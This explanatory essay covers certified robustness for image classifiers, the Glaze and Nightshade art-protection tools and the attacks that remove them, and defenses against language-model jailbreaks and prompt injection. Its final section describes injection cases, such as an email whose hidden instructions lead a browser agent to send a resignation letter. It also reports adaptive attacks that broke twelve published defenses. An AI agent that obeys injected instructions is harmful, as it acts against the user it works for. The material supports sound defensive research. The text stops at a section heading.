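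A certificate for an image classifier is a proof that no change smaller than some radius R alters the prediction for one particular image, though that prediction may be wrong.

Researchers summarize a classifier by its certified accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly and can certify at a given radius. If a classifier keeps 41% accuracy under the best known attack and has a certified accuracy of 35%, its accuracy against a perfect attacker is between 35% and 41%.

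### Bounding a network layer by layer

The simplest way to get a certificate is to work out the range of values each neuron can take under the permitted input changes. Take a network with two inputs, a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, and an attacker who may change each by up to 0.1. Then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.2 and 0.4. The first neuron computes a − b and replaces a negative result with zero, so its output lies between 0 and 0.4. The second computes a + b, which lies between 0.6 and 1.0. The network classifies the input as "cat" if the second neuron's output is larger than the first's. The difference is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so no permitted change alters the classification.

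This method, called interval bound propagation, takes little computation but is pessimistic. The first neuron reaches 0.4 only when a is at its highest, and the second falls to 0.6 only when a is at its lowest. Since a cannot be both at once, the difference never actually drops below 0.4. If the attacker may change each input by 0.2, the method computes a worst case of −0.2 and cannot certify the answer, although the true worst case is 0.2 and the answer is safe. In a deep network these overestimates build up from layer to layer.

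Exact methods avoid the overestimates by splitting each neuron that may or may not output zero into two cases and bounding each case separately. Fifty such neurons give up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion, though a good program can rule out most of them early. The general problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case time of known exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) allowed up to 600 seconds per image.

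Even then, the programs could certify almost nothing about networks that had not been trained for certification. One of De Palma's networks, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, kept 41.6% accuracy under attack but had a certified accuracy of 0.0% on the 500 images checked. Designers therefore train networks on the bounds themselves, adjusting the weights to make the calculated worst case harmless. Oddly, the loosest bounds worked best in training, apparently because the loss changes more smoothly. Networks trained this way are easy to certify but label ordinary images poorly, so newer methods combine the bounds with real attacks during training.

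Other designers limit how far each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, and multiply the limits together. Ten layers that each stretch distances by up to a factor of 2 could together stretch them by up to a factor of 1,024, which would make the certified radius tiny. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network whose layers never increase distances. A single run then gives both the answer and its certificate.

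### Majority votes over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large, because the proof uses only the classifier's output labels. A program makes many copies of the image and adds fresh random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value in each copy. The classifier labels the copies, and the program returns the most common label.

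Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues first proved a guarantee for this method. Cohen and colleagues then found the largest one possible:

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB is the probability that it gives the second most common label. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of the area under the curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. R is a distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

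The formula works because a small change to the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so the votes cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose votes fastest and calculated how far the image must move before even that classifier loses its majority.

Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. If an attacker moves the image by a distance of 0.5, the winning label still gets at least 91% of the votes. At a distance of 1.0 it gets at least 63%, and the certificate ends at 1.16, where the guaranteed share falls to 50%.

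A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over them moves each by about 0.003, or three quarters of one brightness level on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The attacker can also concentrate the change in fewer pixels. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a change of 1.0 is enough to alter one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the radius was wrong. On one graphics card this took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that speed, the 500 ImageNet images they certified take about 15 hours, and all 50,000 in the standard test set would take about two months.

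The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies. Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, although the program gave no answer for 12% of ImageNet pictures.

### How much accuracy researchers have certified

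Layer-by-layer methods usually limit how much each number in the image may change. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 beside accuracy under the AutoAttack program. The 2019 figures, which *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) used for comparison, are for the best of 17 networks at each limit. The 2026 rows are De Palma's, and the certified figures for his adversarially trained networks come from the first 500 test images.

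| Network | Limit per number (levels of 255) | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on bounds, 2019 | 2 | not stated | not stated | 47.5% |
| Trained on bounds and attacks, 2026 | 2 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| Adversarially trained, same design | 2 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Trained on bounds, 2019 | 8 | not stated | not stated | 29.2% |
| Trained on bounds and attacks, 2026 | 8 | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
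| Adversarially trained, same design | 8 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Best uncertified network in Bunzel's comparison | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | none |

At the usual limit of 8 levels, the 2026 network's certified accuracy is within about a point of its accuracy under attack, so the proof now underestimates its robustness only slightly. The main problem is that the network mislabels nearly half of ordinary pictures. De Palma's adversarially trained network of the same design does 23 points better on ordinary pictures and about 5 points better under attack. The best uncertified network leads by much more, partly because it is bigger and was trained on more images. De Palma notes that networks with limited stretching do better than his at this setting.

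On ImageNet, most certified results use the distance R from the smoothing formula.

| Method | Radius | Unaltered images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model, 2022 | 0.5 | 83% | 71% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model, 2022 | 1.0 | 77% | 54% |
| Layers that do not stretch distances, 2026 | 1.0 | 41% | 22% |
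| Smoothing, 2019 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

A group that included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had broken many heuristic defenses, made the large gain in 2022 by using a ready-made diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labeled it. This helps less at larger radii, where the diffusion model can misjudge the noise, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). Hu and colleagues' 2026 network has lower certified accuracy than the 2019 smoothing method at the same radius, but it needs no noisy copies.

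A designer must also choose how much noise (σ) to add. A large σ allows large radii but hides detail that the classifier needs, which is why accuracy on unaltered images falls from 67% to 44% in the 2019 rows. Sun and colleagues train a second model to pick σ for each image, and smooth that model too so that an attacker cannot manipulate its choice. At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, they report a 17% relative improvement in certified accuracy, which would raise 40% to about 47%. The method adds about 60% to the computing needed for each answer.

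Results look best for small radii on small images. Hu and colleagues classify 92.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and certify 81.7% at a radius of 0.14, using generated training images. A comparable method from 2021 reached 74.6% and 61.4%. But a radius of 0.14, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each color value by only about two thirds of one brightness level.

### Why hardly anyone uses them

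Published evidence of certified classifiers in commercial products is hard to find, though companies may keep such use private. An obvious reason not to use them is that they classify ordinary pictures less accurately, while their protection matters only when someone attacks with a small change to the picture.

The certified changes are also very small. Brightening a 224 by 224 picture by 8 levels would hardly bother a viewer, but it moves the picture a distance of about 12, ten times the radius in the worked example. The classifier may well still label the brighter picture correctly, but the certificate does not cover it.

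Computing certificates is expensive too. A company that pays one cent to have a model examine a picture would pay $1,000 to have it examine 100,000 noisy copies. Using fewer copies costs less but gives smaller radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tries to reduce the computation enough for small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. Exact checking of layer-by-layer bounds still takes a lot of computation, even for tiny pictures. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes using machines with four H100 processors each for pictures no larger than 64 by 64 pixels.

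The most serious objection is that researchers defend against this set of changes largely because they can prove something about it. Cohen and colleagues showed that Gaussian noise gives a guarantee of only one shape, which covers every change up to a certain distance and none beyond it. No evidence about attackers went into choosing that shape. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify other shapes, along with negative results. In 2020 several groups proved that if the attacker's limit applies to each pixel value separately, the radius that smoothing can certify shrinks as images get larger, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pixel values.

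For years companies also had little reason to pay for protection against tiny changes, because real attackers seldom seemed to need them, as Gilmer and colleagues had complained. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, argue that this changed when people began asking chatbots to check pictures. The researchers used a basic attack to alter pictures so that models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 described something other than what the pictures showed. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or evade content filters, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and task. The smoothing described above would suit such systems poorly, because it certifies one label and a chatbot answers in sentences.

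### A wrong label with a valid certificate

Ghiasi and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker can obtain certificates for wrong labels. Their "shadow attack" makes a change that is much larger than the certified radius but still looks natural. It lightens or darkens areas of the picture, with penalties for abrupt differences between neighboring pixels and for shifts in color. Against randomized smoothing, which labels a picture by a vote over noisy copies, the attack adjusts the change so that the classifier gives the same wrong label to as many copies as possible, and the smoothing procedure then certifies that label.

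In one example, a smoothed classifier labeled a black swan as a hook and issued a certificate with a large radius. On CIFAR-10, the less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every picture for which the classifier had given an answer. The false certificates also had larger radii on average than those for unaltered pictures, 0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, their average radius was larger only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly. At σ = 0.5 it was 0.38, against 0.61 for unaltered pictures, although the researchers tried only ten of the 1,000 target labels to save computing.

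They also attacked networks trained on layer-by-layer bounds. At the limit of 8 levels, the smaller networks gave a correct label with a certificate to about 28% of natural images and a wrong label with a certificate to about 33% of attacked ones.

This does not refute the proofs, because the certificate for the swan correctly establishes that small changes to the altered picture will not change the label "hook". The attack would matter to anyone who used certificates to decide which pictures to trust, because a picture can have a large radius even after somebody has altered it.

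Certificates can also be wrong because the proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. In 2023 Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein constructed a classifier for which smoothing certified a radius of 1.26, although a point 0.8 away had a different label. They also proposed a repair that adds little computation.

### Aircraft, patches, malware and language models

Proofs have been more useful where a network is small and people can say exactly what it must not do. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. The researchers proved statements such as "if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network will not advise that the way is clear." They also found an input that made one of the networks break another rule. In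 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Collins Aerospace published a joint study of how such proofs could support the approval of a network that predicts how long a mechanical bearing will last. This work is closer to practical use than anything in image classification, but the networks are much smaller than image classifiers.

Some groups have certified classifiers against changes that attackers could plausibly make. A sticker on a road sign, for example, can be as bright as the attacker likes but covers only part of the picture. PatchCleanser, published by Chong Xiang and colleagues in 2022, masks part of the picture in enough different positions that at least one mask hides the whole sticker, then compares the classifier's predictions. If the classifier labels a picture correctly under every pair of masks, no sticker of the assumed size can change the result. On ImageNet,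 this certified 62% of pictures against a square sticker covering 2% of the image, with 84% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Both figures are far better than most in the ImageNet table above, but the designer has to know roughly how large the sticker may be.

In malware detection, Shoumik Saha and colleagues divide a program file into sections, classify each separately and take a vote. An attacker who changes a limited stretch of the file can affect only a few votes. Hu and colleagues also mention certified work on medical images and on the sensors of self-driving cars. These are research results and are not evidence that anyone relies on the methods in practice.

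Robustness is harder to certify for language models because it is unclear what counts as a small change to a sentence. Aounon Kumar and colleagues studied a narrow case in 2023, in which an attacker adds up to 20 tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of a harmful request. Their program removes tokens from the end one at a time and passes every shortened version to a filter. One of these versions is the original request, so a filter that recognizes the original as harmful will also catch the altered one. With a filter based on the model Llama 2, they certified detection of about 92% of harmful requests and correctly passed about 94% of harmless ones. An attacker can avoid the guarantee by rewording the request. Covering insertions in the middle takes many more checks, because the added words could be anywhere.

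### Whether breakers caused the problem

The attackers' success may have pushed designers toward problems that they could solve with a proof, even if the solution was of little use. Certified-defense papers offer some support for this, since they often begin with the heuristic defenses that were broken. A proof also protects its author from being embarrassed by a later attack inside the threat model, a risk that remains for anyone who builds an unproven defense against blurred logos or stickers.

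The amount of research on certified defenses also fits this account. In Zhang's count, more than a quarter of the citations to defense papers came from the review of certified defenses, though a different choice of reviews would change that share. Zhang also cites that review's observation that methods with meaningful guarantees for small models often do not work on larger ones, which leads to further rounds of certification research.

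The critics of heuristic defenses did not insist on proofs. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues asked designers to attack their own defenses competently, and adversarial training remained an accepted defense although it provided no certificate of robustness. Researchers could still publish work on it, and they improved it a great deal.

There is stronger evidence that the problem itself is hard. The best uncertified network still fails on a quarter of CIFAR-10 images, even though its designers could use any method. Cautious proofs are also only part of the reason the certified radii are small. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with changes up to twice the certified radius, they succeeded on about half of the images, so even a perfect proof could not have doubled the radius for those images.

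Certified classifiers are therefore probably weak mostly because the task is difficult. The attackers' standards may have had more influence on which task researchers chose. The results for stickers and malware suggest that researchers could have certified more useful properties earlier if benchmarks had rewarded realistic threat models as much as large radii on CIFAR-10.

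## Glaze, a defense that artists were already using

In 2023, many working artists began making small changes to their pictures to protect their styles from being copied. People had learned to copy an illustrator's style by fine-tuning (further training) an open image generator such as Stable Diffusion on pictures the illustrator had posted online. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that as few as 20 pictures and 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card are enough, and calls someone who does this a mimic. Artists could stop posting, but many find customers that way. In the paper's survey of more than 1,000 people, nearly all of them artists, over half of those who posted work online expected to cut back or already had.

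Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) traces Glaze to an email from Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator. She asked Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago whether Fawkes, its program for hiding faces from facial recognition, would also work on art. It would not, but she told the group about an online meeting of artists, which Zhao attended. The group released Glaze in March 2023.

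### How Glaze changes a picture

An image generator uses a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content and style. Glaze moves those numbers toward a different style. It picks a target style T that is some distance from the artist's own and has an image generator repaint the picture in that style. It then searches for a small change δ to the original picture that makes this distance as small as possible:

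D( Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T)) )

Here x is the original picture, Ω(x, T) is the repainted one, Φ is the feature extractor, and D measures the distance between two lists of numbers. The change δ must stay below a limit, measured on a scale meant to match how different two pictures look to people. The repainted picture shows the same things in the same places, so the search uses most of the permitted change to alter style. Fawkes did poorly on art because it spread the change over everything the extractor records, including shapes and positions.

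A model that trains on enough of these pictures learns the wrong style for the artist. Someone who asks it to imitate a realistic charcoal portraitist may get something closer to an abstract painting.

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze by imitating 13 artists, nine of them historical, and asking working artists to judge the results. When the team trained Stable Diffusion on unprotected pictures, fewer than 5% of the judges thought the mimicry had failed. With Glaze, about 94% did, or 87% when the artist had protected only a quarter of the pictures. The share stayed above 85% when the team tried to defeat Glaze. The threat model included mimics who knew about Glaze and looked for ways around it, so the team could not dismiss a later attack of that kind as unfair.

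Glaze had 2.2 million downloads by early 2024, according to VentureBeat. It reached 5 million about 21 months after its release, and University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* later reported almost 7 million. The number of users is uncertain because some artists download every new version, while others use a web service that needs no download.

### How researchers removed the protection

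In late 2023 another group published IMPRESS, a program meant to remove the protection from pictures. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, ran its code and found that it had little effect except for well-known historical artists whose work the generator had already learned.

A more serious challenge followed on June 17, 2024, when Hönig, Rando and colleagues, including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, released *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. They mostly used low-effort methods, such as adding random noise to the pictures or switching to a different training script.

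The most effective method was noisy upscaling. The mimic adds random noise to a picture and passes it through an upscaler, a ready-made model that enlarges pictures and fills in missing detail. The upscaler replaces the noisy areas with plausible detail, removing the noise and much of Glaze's carefully chosen change.

To test how well cleaning worked, the researchers trained one model on an artist's unprotected pictures and another on protected pictures they had cleaned. Crowd workers compared images from the two models. If cleaning had undone the protection completely, the workers would have preferred the second model about half the time. After noisy upscaling, they preferred it more than 40% of the time in the median case for each tool.

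Most artists were reluctant to take part in the study, and crowd workers may miss differences that an artist would notice. But artists lose income when customers accept a copy, and several artists in the Glaze survey doubted that the public would notice the flaws the artists could see.

Cleaning images worked poorly as a defense for image classifiers, where the attacker acts after the defense is chosen. It works better against Glaze because the artist has to publish first, and the mimic can then choose a cleaning method.

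The Glaze Project, as Zhao's team calls itself, thanked Hönig and colleagues for sharing their findings before publication. It confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0, but said that the method also destroyed detail, especially in faces and textured art. The team had first tested its own copy of the attack, which damaged the art more than the researchers' code did when they later shared it. The team also announced version 2.1, which it says is more resistant, though the results vary a lot between styles.

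### Nightshade and the later attacks

Zhao's group released a second tool, Nightshade, in early 2024, and people had downloaded it more than 2 million times by March 2025. Nightshade disguises what a picture shows, whereas Glaze disguises its style. A photograph of a cow may look to a model like one of an old car. Zhao said on Big Brains, a University of Chicago podcast, that 100 or 200 such pictures can teach a model that cows have bumpers. Heather Zheng, who leads the group with him, said the aim was to make unauthorized training expensive enough that companies would prefer to pay artists.

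*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) attacked this plan with a program that learns from public examples what the changes look like, then detects and removes them. According to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, the program recognized Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy.

Detection alone might not hurt artists, because a company that finds a Nightshade picture and discards it has done what the artist wanted. Removing Nightshade is worse, because the company can then train on the picture. If the removal program is cheap to run, it also defeats Zheng's plan to make such training expensive.

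Glaze is free, but its makers keep the source code private to make adaptive attacks harder. LightShed shows that an attacker can still learn a lot from the altered pictures without seeing the code.

Attacks have also become easier to carry out. An earlier attack, INSIGHT, removed Mist's protection by photographing the protected picture and then using a carefully tuned procedure to gradually adjust the file to match the photograph. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that ordinary image-editing models, which people may already have, can replace such specialized attacks.

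### Flaws that nobody can patch

A week after the 2024 study appeared, Carlini replied to messages about him that Zhao had posted on a public Discord server with 15,000 members. By Carlini's account, Zhao accused him of not caring whether his work improved security. Carlini's answer depends on whether the maker of a system can patch a flaw.

When Carlini and his colleagues found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, they gave OpenAI the usual 90 days before publishing, because the company could change its service and protect everyone at once. If someone broke AES, people could switch to a new cipher, but anyone who had saved old encrypted messages could read them. Carlini thinks Glaze is like AES. A mimic can download an artist's pictures, wait until somebody finds a way around Glaze, and then train a model on them. A new version protects only pictures that the artist has not yet posted.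 Every day of delay lets more artists post pictures they cannot take back, so he called early publication "strictly better."

Zhao argued on Big Brains that it is not too late to protect pictures already posted. AI companies keep looking for new data, he said, so an artist can delete an old picture and post a protected one, which the companies will collect as new. Carlini's work gives this some support. Some large collections of training data contain links instead of pictures, and his team showed that anyone who bought an expired domain could change what later users of a collection downloaded. An artist who replaces a picture at the same link can do something similar. At Carlini's suggestion, the owners of these collections added checks for altered files, but a check that rejects the new picture also keeps it out of training.

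None of this helps against a mimic who has already saved 20 pictures, which is the kind Glaze was mainly meant to stop. Carlini is therefore right about the most important threat.

The Glaze team objected mainly to what it took to be the study's message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. It compared Glaze to spam filters and antivirus programs, which are useful although attackers sometimes get past them. The comparison is only partly apt, because an improved spam filter protects its users from then on, and the spam that got through earlier has mostly done its harm, whereas a picture with outdated protection stays exposed as long as somebody wants to copy the artist. Still, if a mimic gives up this year, the artist avoids a year of competition, and may care more about that than about permanent safety.

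Zhao also argues that artists have few alternatives. He says companies can ignore opt-out lists, and artists have no way to prove that a model trained on their work. Hönig and colleagues recommend looking for non-technological solutions. The Glaze Project agrees in part, describing Glaze as protection for artists until laws catch up. But copyright may not help much against mimicry, because it protects particular works and not styles. OpenAI has blocked some requests for the styles of living artists, but this does not affect people who run open models at home.

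### What artists lost and gained in June 2024

Publishing the study put artists who had already posted Glazed pictures at greater risk. Their pictures were already vulnerable, but mimics could now read how to remove the protection. The added risk was probably modest, because the methods used common tools and some mimics would have tried them anyway. These artists also learned from the study that they might need to replace old pictures or take them down.

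Artists who were about to post new work had more to gain from prompt disclosure. Downloads rose from 2.2 million to 5 million in roughly eleven months of 2024, or about 8,000 to 9,000 a day. At that rate, people would have downloaded the tool about 750,000 more times during a 90-day wait, while the researchers already knew how to defeat it. Many of those would have been repeat downloads, but the figure gives a rough idea of how many people a delay could have affected. The Glaze team could also improve its tool quickly once it knew about the attack, so a longer wait would have helped it little.

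These benefits depend on artists hearing the news and acting on it. People kept downloading Glaze by the million after the study, so many artists probably either didn't hear about it or decided, like Zhao, that some protection was better than none. The Glaze Project's website could also confuse them. One page describes Glaze as "not a permanent solution" and lists noisy upscaling as a known attack, but also says that adding noise or resizing a picture does not break Glaze, although noisy upscaling combines noise with a kind of resizing.

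Carlini's word "strictly" is too strong, because publication did teach some mimics how to get around Glaze. As a student, he also found a flaw in his university's enrollment system that nobody could fix, because its developers had left long before, and he kept it secret for years. Students had to use that system, so a warning would not have helped them. Artists could post less or stop trusting Glaze, though both were costly for those who found their customers online. Publishing promptly after warning the Glaze team was probably the better choice for most artists.

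### The strongest mimic or the usual one

Researchers usually judge a defense by the best attack anyone can find. Critics of research on image classifiers had complained that this standard ignored what real attackers do, and Zhao similarly argued that protection need not be perfect. A typical mimic is a hobbyist with a home computer, and many may give up when their first attempt produces the wrong style.

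But the 2024 study did not rely on an especially strong attacker. A hobbyist can add noise and run an upscaler, and people who make AI pictures often use upscalers already. An ordinary mimic also becomes more capable whenever someone releases an attack as a downloadable program.

How long a defense has to last therefore matters as much as who attacks it. A company can judge its spam filter by today's spammers because it can change the filter next week. An artist cannot change a picture that a mimic has saved, so Glaze has to withstand the methods that become available to ordinary people while the style is still worth copying. It has not met that standard, but it may still help an artist who mainly needs to discourage casual copying for a year or two.

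Whether it does so in practice is an open question. Shan, Hönig and their colleagues all tested mimicry they had carried out themselves. Researchers could get better evidence from the websites where people share models that copy particular artists, by comparing how often working models appear for artists who use Glaze and for similar artists who don't.

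## Defenses for language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. The attacker is the person using the model. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read while it works for someone else. An applicant might hide a line in a CV that makes a recruiter's model recommend an interview. Injection is most dangerous for agents, models that can act through tools such as email or a web browser.

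OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack the company found on its own browser agent. The attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email while doing so and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website form. They can prevent it by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this does not work for language models. A model receives the developer's instructions,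 the user's request and any documents as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give some of the text less authority, but nothing in the model enforces the boundary between instructions and data.

### Twelve defenses in October 2025

Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, most of them against prompt injection. The papers introducing most of these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The group used automated attacks that write a text, try it on the defended model, score the result and use the score to improve the text. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defenses by hand.

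| Kind of defense | Number tested | How it works | Success rate of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | 3 | Extra text in the prompt reminds the model what to follow | Above 95% against all three |
| Training on attacks | 3 | Developers train the model to resist examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | Another model flags suspicious text | Above 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
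| Hidden checks | 2 | A secret test looks for signs that the text has redirected the model | 95% against one; the other failed in every case |

Two of the defenses that add instructions had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard benchmark. A defense that relied on training had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which the new attack raised to 96%.

One of the hidden checks, called MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless request for a summary in place of the user's request. If the model still tries the same actions, the instructions for them probably came from the document. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% with full information, so hiding the design would have helped only a little.

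On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in the competition collectively succeeded every time. There were hundreds of them, so a single attacker would probably do worse. Nasr and colleagues also gave the automated attacks plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, access to the filter's confidence score, which an outsider may not see. They wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort and computing power that would take. They accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

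### What a 1% success rate hides

A benchmark of attacks is a fixed list of texts, often written against older models. If a defense is trained on similar texts, a good score may show only that it recognizes them, and attackers can use others. Training image classifiers on a fixed set of adversarial examples had failed earlier for the same reason.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure can do better. David C therefore advises companies to log failed attempts to use tools, since these may come from someone still refining the attack text.

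### Why the field had to learn this again

By 2020 nearly all designers of image defenses were at least trying adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues judge that tests of language-model defenses are now worse than tests in adversarial machine learning were a decade ago. This is probably partly because language models attracted many researchers who had not worked on image defenses. But inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because David Wagner, Carlini's co-author on the attacks of 2017 and 2018, helped design two of the twelve defenses. Chawin Sitawarin helped design one of those two and then helped write the paper that broke it.

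The available automated attacks were also much weaker than those for images. Attacks on images follow the gradient in tiny steps, which text does not allow because words are discrete. One well-known gradient attack on language models tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce about 20 tokens of text. Designers often ran such attacks with little compute and without adapting them to their own defense, or reused saved attack texts. Skilled people usually did better than automated attacks, but hiring them is expensive, and a benchmark score is easy to report in a paper.

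Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the problems have also become harder to define, solve and evaluate. It was easy to check whether an attack had fooled an image classifier. For jailbreaks, researchers have to decide whether an answer is harmful, and people without the relevant expertise find it hard to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Researchers therefore often use another language model as the judge. A defense whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly because the two make the same mistakes.

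Jailbreak attacks also have no natural limit on the attacker's input. Allowing only tiny changes makes sense for pictures because a large change could alter the correct label. But a chatbot should never explain how to make nerve gas, whatever the user types, so researchers allow any input. Many companies update their models without announcing it, which makes it hard for others to repeat a test.

Prompt injection is easier to measure than jailbreaking because anyone can check whether the agent followed the attacker's instruction, such as sending an email. The tests still need realistic tools and tasks, which take a lot of work to build.

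Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field is finally studying real security problems, as critics such as Gilmer had asked. But when researchers gave up the artificial limit, they also lost the exact rules that had made it so hard to dispute that a defense was broken. Rando and colleagues suggest that authors state whether a paper aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding, and that authors with the second aim choose narrow problems they can define formally.

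They also respond to the claim that newer models are harder to attack. They think this may be true of typical attacks, but that resistance to the best attacks has barely improved. This weakness matters more as models become more capable, because a rare successful attack can then do more harm.

### Limiting what injected text can cause

Some of the researchers who broke these defenses have also worked on an approach that assumes attackers will sometimes fool the model. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, including Tramèr, point out that adversarial examples remain unsolved for images after more than a decade of work, and they do not expect a robust language model soon. They propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system around it should make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful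 action.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to her boss. An ordinary agent reads the calendar and then decides what to do next, so an attacker who can add a calendar entry can influence that decision. Under a pattern called plan-then-execute, the agent commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss, before it reads anything. Text in the calendar then can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change the contents of the email. Control-flow integrity has the same limitation, since it restricts where a program can jump but not what happens to its data.

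A stricter pattern uses two models. One plans the work and uses the tools but never receives untrusted text, while the other reads that text and has no tools. If the second model finds an address in a document, ordinary software stores it under a label. The first model can then have the software send a message to whatever is stored under that label, without reading the address.

Other patterns give up more flexibility. To collect this month's invoices, an agent could have a separate model check whether each file is one of them and answer only yes or no. A malicious file could be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it could not make the agent send other files to the attacker. If a customer-service bot only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results, injected text in those results cannot affect it.

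CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, takes this idea further. One model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before each use of a tool. For example, a policy could forbid sending a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email. This goes beyond allowing or forbidding email altogether, because an agent that may send email could send private data in a message that looks ordinary.

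Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email and bookings. In the revised version of their paper, it completed 77% of the tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. The loss is modest, but the simulated tasks may not resemble a company's actual work, and someone has to write the policies CaMeL enforces. The loss is probably larger when the agent has to act on what it reads, such as instructions in a colleague's email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees.

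*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's programs inherit features of Python, such as its error handling, that make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. Policies that require the user to approve doubtful actions also have a weakness, because tired people approve things they shouldn't.

These designs come close to defense by construction, although they rule out only some of the harm. They already assume that an attacker controls the model that reads the injected text, so a better injection does not defeat them. The attacker has to find a mistake in the policy or in the ordinary software around the model, and programmers know much more about finding and fixing such mistakes than about fixing flaws in a model. The mechanism comes from older ideas, such as giving each program only the access it needs, but the attack papers gave designers a good reason to stop relying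 on the model.

### Filters that paid attackers have tested

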